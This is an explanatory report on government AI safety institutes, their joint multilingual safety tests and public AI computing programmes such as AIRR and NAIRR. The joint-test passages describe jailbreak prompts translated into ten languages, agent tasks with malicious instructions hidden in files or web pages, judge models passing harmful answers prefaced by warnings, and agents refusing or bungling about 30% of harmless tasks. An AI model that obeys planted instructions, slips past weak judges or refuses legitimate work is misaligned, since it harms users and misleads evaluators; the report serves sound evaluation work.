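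This is less of a conflict than it would be at UK AISI, because the lab's first job is to defend against disease, not to judge its sponsors' models. Good vaccine research remains useful whoever supplied the computing. But the lab will also study risks that AI creates and help the medicines regulator prepare rules for AI-designed medicines. Both kinds of work affect companies that sell models to biologists. A finding that a sponsor's model had made an attack easier would test the lab's independence.

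The government also plans to seek philanthropic money for the lab, which would reduce its reliance on the two companies. It has not yet given details of the advisory committee. The lab's independence would be easier to judge if the committee had no members from the sponsors, and if the agreements barred a company from vetoing a publication or withdrawing its credits because of one. It would also help if UK AISI, rather than the lab, assessed whether the sponsors' models are dangerous.

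### Could the institutes do without people from the industry?

The best reply to worries about industry influence is that much of the expertise is in the companies. Few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model or seen one before its developer added safeguards. An institute that refused to hire from the industry might be independent but miss a dangerous capability. Transformer reports that the American centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and Christiano's experience at OpenAI is part of the reason.

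This is a good reason to hire from companies, but institutes still need safeguards when staff assess their former employers. For example, a former Anthropic researcher could lead tests of OpenAI's models and a former OpenAI researcher could lead tests of Anthropic's, while colleagues from universities checked both. This would be harder at a centre with a few dozen staff than at UK AISI, because a small team may have only one person who understands a particular kind of test. If that person has just left the company being tested, the centre has to choose between a conflict of interest and a weaker evaluation.

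## What do institutes in other countries do, and what does joint work add?

Outside Britain and the United States, governments have mostly added AI testing to organisations they already had. This saves the time and money needed to set up a new institute, but it makes the bodies hard to compare, because an "AI safety institute" may be a unit inside a regulator, a university research centre or an office that coordinates ministries.

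| Body | Host | Main activity | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI (2025) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, as a secretariat for several ministries | Writes guidance and coordinates the ministries | Guide to red-teaming (2024) |
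| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Researches test methods | Scoring guide for a ten-language safety test (2025) |
| INESIA, France | No organisation of its own; two government departments steer it | Coordinates existing public laboratories and agencies | Paper on testing with limited resources (2026) |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | India's IT ministry | Funds research at universities and other partners | Projects to detect deepfakes |
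| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a public research institute | Tests models and studies their risks | Study of how a model's size affects its safety as an agent (2025) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funds and carries out research | Paper on what evaluators should publish (2026) |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Tests models and advises the government | None yet comparable; Australian researchers reran a Mandarin safety test in 2025, before it opened |

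Japan's institute serves many ministries, so it is better suited to guidance than enforcement. It has done more testing than its early statements suggested, and by 2025 it was running safety tests in Japanese.

Singapore's institute is based at a university, which makes it easier to employ researchers who want to publish. France avoided recruiting new staff by linking its cyber-security agency, its computer science institute, its measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. India similarly has a small centre that pays universities to do the research. Such networks are quick to set up, but the coordinator can't simply reassign another organisation's staff when an urgent test comes up.

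South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, a protection that the British and American institutes lack.

### China

China has no single institute. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 and links universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to, while its members do most of the technical work.

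Chinese regulators have a power that their British and American counterparts lack. They require companies to assess many public chatbots and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. But these tests mainly concern unlawful content, including political content, and reveal little about whether a model could break into a company's network. The Asia Society's finding that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate models is therefore more accurate for dangerous abilities than for content.

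### What the international network decides

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

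After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and said that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name drops "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with the names of their own institutes. It describes the work fairly well, since members had mostly discussed how to test models.

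The network makes no binding decisions, and it cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. Its members also have different aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. It added that the consensus emerging in San Diego reflected much of the centre's own work. When a country writes the first draft of a method, there is a good chance that others will adopt it.

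The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. Members plan to agree next on guidance for testing agents. UK AISI has also promised international standards for the G20 to discuss, so the network's methods may reach governments outside it.

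### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests:

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of three benchmarks |
| Safeguards and cyber, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for safeguards | 10 in the safeguards test |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber | 9 in the fraud and leaks test |

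*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the network's testing pilot as a proof of concept. On the pilot's multilingual knowledge benchmark, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The English set had about 700 prompts on privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. Participants translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran them all through both models. A third model assessed whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language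 checked its assessments. Where they disagreed with the model, the human verdict counted.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, though every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. Unexpectedly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

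The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Two models each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages or moving money. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third group contained ambiguous requests, such as one to email someone who shared a name with another contact.

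The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, well below the scores in the earlier chat test. Refusing or bungling a harmless task usually counted as a failure too, so a failure did not necessarily mean that the agent had caused harm. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

A model can also look safe because it lacks skill. Canadian testers found that the agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. They concluded that this was because the models were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi, and predicted that agents would become less safe in that language as they became more capable. A government that saw only the pass rate might conclude that the agents were safer in Farsi.

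### Why the same test can give different results

In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings but on slightly different computing set-ups, to see how much this affected the results. The joint tests also showed several other reasons why two institutes might get different results.

An institute that relied on automated scoring could get a different result just by changing the judge model. In the second exercise, the judge model and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. It also reached different verdicts on two versions of one story, which differed in language and in whether the hero had a Western or an Afghan name. In tests of agents, the rate of disagreement ranged across languages from 15% to 36%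 for one judge model and from 23% to 41% for another.

Human reviewers also disagreed, for example about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name counted as a leak. Most languages in the second exercise had only a few reviewers, and only one person judged the Farsi answers.

Local law can also affect how reviewers grade an answer. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, there was no copyright to infringe. A reviewer in a country that still protects the poem could reasonably have marked the same answer differently.

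Another problem with the Cantonese results is that one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and a further 42% in Mandarin. Its score therefore mostly measures how safely it answers Cantonese speakers in other languages. This is useful because those speakers would get the same replies, but it doesn't show how safe the model's answers would be if it learned to write Cantonese.

Chance is a further source of disagreement. In the cyber part of the third exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models the same capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, and then varied the settings. On 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If each of those 45 tasks were a coin toss, two institutes that each ran the benchmark once with identical settings would disagree on about 22 of them. Most of the disagreements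 would cancel out in the total, but the two scores could easily differ by five tasks, or 6 percentage points. In the exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

Settings had a smaller effect than the testers expected. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's.

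Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. This result is now dated, because UK AISI later found that newer models make much better use of a large token budget. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need more tokens.

Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed every time. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The testers noted that a better model could have found a way round many of the faults, but they may still have lowered the scores.

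These findings are the strongest argument for joint testing. An institute that works alone can mistake a quirk of its own set-up for a property of the model. Yet joint tests have not kept pace with AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint tests published after July 2025. Pairs of members still work together, as the British and American institutes did on Kimi K3, but the other eight members learn less from that than they would from running a test themselves.

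### What a country without frontier developers gains

A country whose companies build no frontier models still uses them, often in languages that developers test poorly. The clearest benefit of having its own testers is that they can find problems an English-language test would miss. In one example, a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making illegal guns. The automated judge accepted both the English answer, which was to avoid the neighbour and call the authorities, and the Farsi answer, which was to try talking to the neighbour directly.

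Testing can also help a government choose what to buy. In Kiswahili, the two models in the second exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, which would mean up to 310 more unacceptable answers from the weaker model per 1,000 harmful requests. But the network's report calls the models only A and B when it gives their scores, so a Kenyan ministry cannot tell which one to avoid. The testers wanted to improve methods, not rank products, and anonymity probably made cooperation easier. A national institute that wants to advise buyers will need to run its own tests and name the models, at least to its own government.

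The third benefit is influence over how others test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, which brought risks familiar to Kenyans into an international test. Canada's reviewers objected to some of the scoring rules. One rule required them to accept an answer explaining how to make a fake video of a public figure, because the answer included a warning. Few institutes that only downloaded a finished benchmark would have had a chance to object before its designers revised it.

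Countries outside the network have no such chance. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, says she wants to link the institutes to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from many regions. She argues that this would give more of the world a say in what testers measure. The panel's first report assesses AI's implications for humanity, so the panel could help choose priorities, but someone would still have to build and run the tests.

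Finally, joint work helps small institutes, which can learn from colleagues who have run such tests before. They can also use Inspect, Britain's testing software, and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, which holds the prompts from the second exercise. Australia had no institute in 2025, but its researchers ran models in both of that year's exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists five research groups that supplied expertise for the agent exercise, including the national science agency's Data61 and the non-profit Gradient Institute.

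### Taking part without being in charge

Joint tests help some members more than others. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
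| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya moved from checking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring guide. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the faults in the Kiswahili scoring but did not control it. Nothing in the public record shows that Kenya has the right to repeat the test when a new model appears.

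National wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Canada's record is much like Kenya's. Either country may have chosen its role. The published reports may also leave out some of what the smaller participants did, and the credits are not always consistent. The Australian government, for instance, names Japan as a leader of the agent exercise, while the report on it credits only Singapore and Britain.

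Lack of computing power is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of high-end GPU time for a study of speech recognition in two African languages. South African universities built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 tweets using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Both teams chose their own questions and published freely. Projects that relied on free credits from AI companies had less secure access to computing, because the companies could decline to renew the credits.

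These projects tested released or locally developed models on fairly narrow tasks, so they do not show that a small team could test an unreleased frontier model. None of the African benchmarking projects reported early access to one.

Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to lead at least one part of it, run models directly and keep the right to reuse the materials. This would make the tests slower and perhaps less consistent. It would be worth the trouble if the aim is to end up with ten capable institutes, but one experienced leader is better if the aim is only to get a result quickly.

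### Should institutes specialise?

Ten small institutes that all try to cover everything may each do it badly. One proposal is to divide the work, so that one institute concentrates on cyber-attacks, for example, and another on biology. Suppose ten institutes have 20 technical staff each, there are five fields, and a team needs eight people to test a field properly. If every institute covers all five fields, the network has 50 teams of four, all too small. If each institute covers two fields instead, the network has 20 teams of eight, with four teams for each field. Each institute also has four people left over to test in local languages and advise its government.

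The overlap in this example is deliberate. If each field had only one team, nobody could catch the kinds of error that the joint tests revealed, and other members would depend entirely on that team's government. The United States halted public reports in 2026, which shows how serious that risk is. Security rules limit sharing even between friendly governments, so a country that worries about a particular weapon may still want its own experts on it.

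Work on methods and software is easier to divide than other work because countries can share the results freely. Members have already begun to divide the writing. In 2026, Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada about what evaluators should publish, and France about what to do first when staff and computing are short. The French paper advises testers to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to try a quick version before a long one. This is sensible advice for a small institute, which can skip a test if no official would act on the result.

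Language testing is the hardest work to hand over to a foreign institute. The network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, and those were among the languages in which its automated judges were least reliable. An outside institute can hire translators, but it is less likely than an Indian one to know which frauds are common in India or how people there phrase a request to a chatbot. A small country might therefore do best to test its own languages and one other field well, and rely on at least two foreign institutes for the rest. It would still need a few people who could tell when those institutes' results conflicted and find out why.

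## Why do governments pay for AI computing, and how do researchers get it?

Most of the AI computing power that governments pay for goes to people outside government. UK AISI has priority access to Britain's publicly funded computers, but the government built them mainly for university researchers and small firms. Governments give several reasons for this spending, and which users should get priority depends on the reason.

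### What the computing is for

Public computing can support research that companies have little reason to fund, such as a study that might show a popular product to be unsafe. One of NAIRR's goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security and trust" (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Such research is most useful when researchers choose their own questions and can publish unwelcome answers.

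Public computing can also help train specialists. When the NSF invited bids to run NAIRR, one reason it gave was that many educators lack the tools to train students. The Department of Energy wants to train 100,000 American science and technology professionals over the next decade. Training requires many small allocations, because students need to use the computers themselves. Some of the students will later join AI companies, but training them also gives safety institutes more people to recruit from.

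A third aim is scientific discovery, which often needs much larger allocations of computing time. The US Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Most such projects use AI without studying it. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor may be excellent science, but the government cannot use it to find out whether a chatbot can help someone hack a hospital.

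Governments also want to help domestic firms. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* links the programme to the UK government's "growth agenda". Small firms can use the machines to develop products before launch. Unlike academics, who are expected to publish, firms will usually want to keep their results private.

Finally, governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The Department of Energy presented its Genesis agreements with 24 organisations as part of a plan to "reduce dependence on foreign adversaries", according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). In Britain, the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* calls Isambard-AI, the largest AIRR machine, "sovereign". Its chips come from the American company Nvidia, so Britain controls who uses the machine but not the supply of chips for the next one. That control is still useful. When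 American export controls cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, a researcher in Bristol could have kept using any open-weight model already stored there.

These aims compete because a GPU can do only one job at a time. The largest AIRR awards of 2026 were for "AI for Science" priority areas. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, lists these areas in its *AIRR compute opportunity* as materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven research. The list doesn't include research on AI's own risks, though a researcher in that field could still apply for a smaller award.

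### The gap between universities and companies

A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to a survey of academics cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Allen and Taufer also report that companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models and that the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from universities.

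Companies count their GPUs in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of somewhat under 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that university clusters have considerably fewer resources than national and industrial systems. The gap is also widening, because university capacity has grown by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, computing power would grow 2.3-fold at universities over five years and almost 18-fold in industry.

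Yet a good deal of AI research needs only a few GPUs. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024 in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* and found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very many. They found no strong difference between academic and company papers, perhaps because academics choose questions that four GPUs can answer and companies don't publish their largest projects. The data are incomplete, since only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs were used. When the researchers asked authors directly, 46% reported using more than their paper indicated.

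Not every researcher regards compute as the main obstacle. In a survey described in *Resource Democratization*, more than 500 AI researchers worried more about talent and data than about compute, and academics differed little from company researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that heavy users of compute were more concerned about it, and that most respondents considered grants useful, though many wanted compute too. The survey predates ChatGPT, so compute may worry more researchers now. However, researchers who cannot pay an engineer to prepare their data still have little use for free GPU hours.

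Researchers also disagree about what extra compute achieves. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations, although those institutions may also have better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) uses papers from leading language-processing conferences to argue that more compute does not guarantee influence.

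### Owning, renting and accepting donations

A government can buy a machine, pay for time on a commercial cloud, or ask companies to donate computing time and access to their models.

| Method | Cost to the government | Control | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machine | High at the start; low per hour if the machine stays busy | The government decides who uses it and for what | Several years, until the chips are out of date |
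| Purchased or subsidised cloud time | No building cost; often a higher price per hour | The government chooses the users, but the provider sets the terms | As long as the budget lasts |
| Donated company credits | Little or nothing | The company decides what to give and may attach conditions | Until the company stops giving |

An owned machine costs almost as much when idle as when busy. The British government says it will have invested over £350 million in AIRR's two current clusters by 2030. If all of that money went on Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs and they ran for five years, they could supply about 239 million GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour). Each hour used would cost about £1.83 ($2.40) if the GPUs were busy 80% of the time, and twice as much if they were busy 40% of the time. Ignoring the second cluster's share of the money makes this estimate too high, but leaving out costs would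 make it too low if the £350 million excludes some electricity and staff.

Cloud time can cost far more. A presentation from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research-software programme, put the price of eight H100s from Amazon at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 per GPU hour. Cloud prices have fallen since then, and large customers get discounts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 hours to train Grok 4 at a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per GPU hour. A busy public machine therefore compares well on price with a small cloud contract, but a government shouldn't expect to produce computing much more cheaply than a large company does.

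The cloud is better for short or irregular jobs. A university that needed eight GPUs for one week would have paid about $16,800 at the 2024 price, without building anything or waiting for delivery. But some cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in the companies that do, which is awkward for a researcher studying those models.

Owning the machines gives a government the most control in an emergency. UKRI warns applicants for its large awards that the government may pause their access to meet urgent national needs. UK AISI could therefore, in principle, get extra capacity quickly, but this would delay other research, such as work on cancer. Government-owned machines don't stay available to researchers indefinitely, however. In October 2026 UKRI removed Dawn, an AIRR machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, from its entry-level scheme and replaced it with a newer machine.

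Donations cost taxpayers the least, and they can include access to closed models that no government machine could run. But researchers who depend on a company's credits have a reason not to offend it, as do evaluators who need its permission to test a model.

Some arrangements combine these methods. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee operates a machine called Lux and supplies its space, power and cooling, but leases the hardware. A laboratory official described this to GovCIO as "a true co-investment model". A lease lowers the initial cost and may make it easier to replace the chips.

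### The main programmes

| Programme | Method | Size | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Public machines and company donations | About 900 research teams and educators served in two and a half years | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Moving from pilot to permanent service |
| Genesis Mission, United States | National-laboratory machines and company contributions | 297 projects in the first year | Over $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, all pledged | Running; budget for 2027 undecided |
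| AIRR, United Kingdom | State-funded machines | 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | Over £350 million by 2030, and an extra £1 billion for expansion | Running |
| AI factories, European Union | Publicly funded supercomputers with support staff | 19 selected by October 2025 | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputers | Some running, others under construction in late 2025 |
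| AI gigafactories, European Union | Public–private partnerships | Up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each | €20 billion fund | Planned |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised time on private clouds | More than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 | About $1.25 billion over five years for the whole mission | Running |
| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Public machines, private data centres and subsidies for small firms | Several separate schemes | Up to C$2 billion over five years | Announced in December 2024 |
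| CalCompute, California | Planned public cloud | Not decided | Depends on the state legislature | Framework due by 1 January 2027 |
| Empire AI, New York | Machines shared by a group of universities | Expanding in stages | More than $500 million, public and private | Running |

NAIRR mostly connects researchers with resources that other organisations own. The NSF counts over 25 private partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among those that joined at the start. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but in September the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money, $7 million a year, will pay for a national portal, training and user support, but would buy few chips. NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both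 parties reintroduced a bill to establish it.

The Genesis Mission has far more money. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and within a month the Department of Energy announced $320 million of awards to start building the mission's shared platform. One part of it is the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data for national laboratories, companies and other researchers, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

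According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities. The $5 billion is therefore not a computing budget. In July the Department of Energy (2026) put company pledges at more than $800 million, including computing credits, model access, expertise and some cash.

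By late November the industry total had reached $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work across three offices at about $468 million. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, says a lack of money is limiting its scale. He also rejects reports that his office has diverted other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

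Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is smaller and consists mostly of two machines. Isambard-AI opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips in 1,362 nodes (individual computers within the cluster), according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Zenith, in Cambridge, began an early-access service in August 2026 with AMD chips. In January 2026, insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that the government was spending £36 million to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold. Having two chip suppliers makes AIRR less vulnerable to one company's prices or delays, but both are American. The government wants AIRR to have at least 20 times its January 2025 capacity by 2030.

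The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with technical help, and start-ups and small firms are among their main intended users. The planned gigafactories are meant to train very large models, so they serve industrial policy more than independent research. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI.

India instead paid private providers to offer GPU time at a subsidised price, which averages less than a dollar an hour. This let it offer many GPUs quickly without building a national supercomputer. Canada divided its money between public supercomputers, private data centres and a fund that helps smaller firms pay for computing. It therefore has to decide how much to spend on assets it controls and how much on recurring bills.

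Some American states have also set up or planned computing programmes. New York's Empire AI gives universities a shared computing facility in Buffalo, funded by the state, the universities and philanthropists. California passed a law in September 2025 that provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### One application, from form to GPU hours

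Suppose a researcher at a British university wants to find out how easily further training removes an open-weight model's safeguards. They would naturally start with AIRR's Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours and has no closing date. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* sets out the procedure.

The researcher needs an employment contract that lasts longer than the project. She creates an account on AIRRPortal, the programme's website, using her university email address, because a Gmail address would count against the application. She then accepts the terms, finds the open call and fills in an online form about the project, the team and which machine she wants. She also uploads one document about her organisation and compliance with the rules, and a second that answers the assessment questions. Only the second document is scored. An application that contains a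 link to an outside website is ineligible.

A member of the delivery team then carries out a "light touch" review, considering whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. The last criterion is better suited to the aim of helping the economy than to the aim of independent research. Our researcher could probably satisfy it, since UKRI lists models' resistance to attack among its suggested topics, but someone whose project questioned government policy might find it harder.

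The reviewers put each application in one of three tiers. Every two weeks they allocate the available hours, starting with the top tier and giving priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. If there are too many good applications, they choose partly at random, because dozens of similar short proposals are hard to rank reliably. If any hours are left, they may also give them to middle-tier applications, again chosen partly at random. If a researcher has a two-thirds chance in each round and applies again after one failure, her overall chance of success is 8 in 9. She has to resubmit, because the reviewers don't automatically reconsider unsuccessful applications.

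The researcher should have access about a month after applying. UKRI sends an offer letter, she completes an equality monitoring form, and the portal sends her a link to the project. The system then sets up her accounts, storage and permissions within seconds. She has three months to use the hours. If she uses more than 90% of them while enough time remains, she can make one request for 50% more.

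The award includes no money, so her university has to pay her and any assistants. A company also has to contribute, because a free GPU hour counts as a subsidy. For a small firm's feasibility study, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the hours were worth £20,000, the project would have to cost at least £28,571, and the firm would pay the remaining £8,571. For work closer to a finished product, the limit falls to 45%, and the firm's share would rise to £24,444.

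Larger projects face more scrutiny and have fewer chances to apply:

| AIRR route | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | No closing date |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | No closing date |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | Closed January 2026 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed July 2026 |

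The Innovator route expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until the project had proved workable, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours. This keeps people from reserving a large part of the machine for software that doesn't run on it. For an AI for Science call, the UK government appointed independent panels of researchers and computing experts to judge, among other things, whether the work could be done without AIRR.

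One large call offered about 8 million GPU hours in total, with 200,000 to 1 million for each project, according to UKRI. That is enough for 8 to 40 projects. The total equals about two months of Isambard-AI's entire capacity, so a few large awards can leave noticeably less for everyone else.

### What the whole of Isambard-AI could train

The compute used to train a model is the number of GPUs, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the number of seconds. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, with 40% of that speed achieved over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the calculation is:

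5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Advertised speeds can make the machine look more powerful. A 2023 presentation by STFC, a British research council, put Isambard-AI's speed for AI at more than 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or almost 4 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and quicker to process than the 16-bit numbers assumed in the calculation above and commonly used for training.

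The result is within the range for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it describes as similar to GPT-4. Britain's best public machine could therefore have trained a leading 2023 model in about three months. A training run on it would pass the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk in 53 days.

Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 30 times the result above, so Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match it. Newer models have probably taken more, but their developers seldom publish how much.

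Even the GPT-4 comparison is generous, because it assumes that nobody else uses Isambard-AI for 90 days and that nothing breaks. The run would take about 11.8 million GPU hours, enough for almost 1,200 Gateway awards. A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run, along with suitable data and people who have done such a run before. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the biggest company site in late 2025 could complete over 20 such runs a month. Isambard-AI would complete about one every three or four months.

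Britain's planned twentyfold expansion is unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it increases twentyfold in less than two years, whereas the British plan allows about five. A government that wants a public machine able to train frontier models would have to keep spending on the scale of a frontier company.

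### What a small share allows

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours is enough to run between four and five GPUs continuously for three months. For an academic who already has four, it roughly doubles the computing she can do in that time. The award can support a lot of work because adapting and testing a model take far less compute than training one from scratch.

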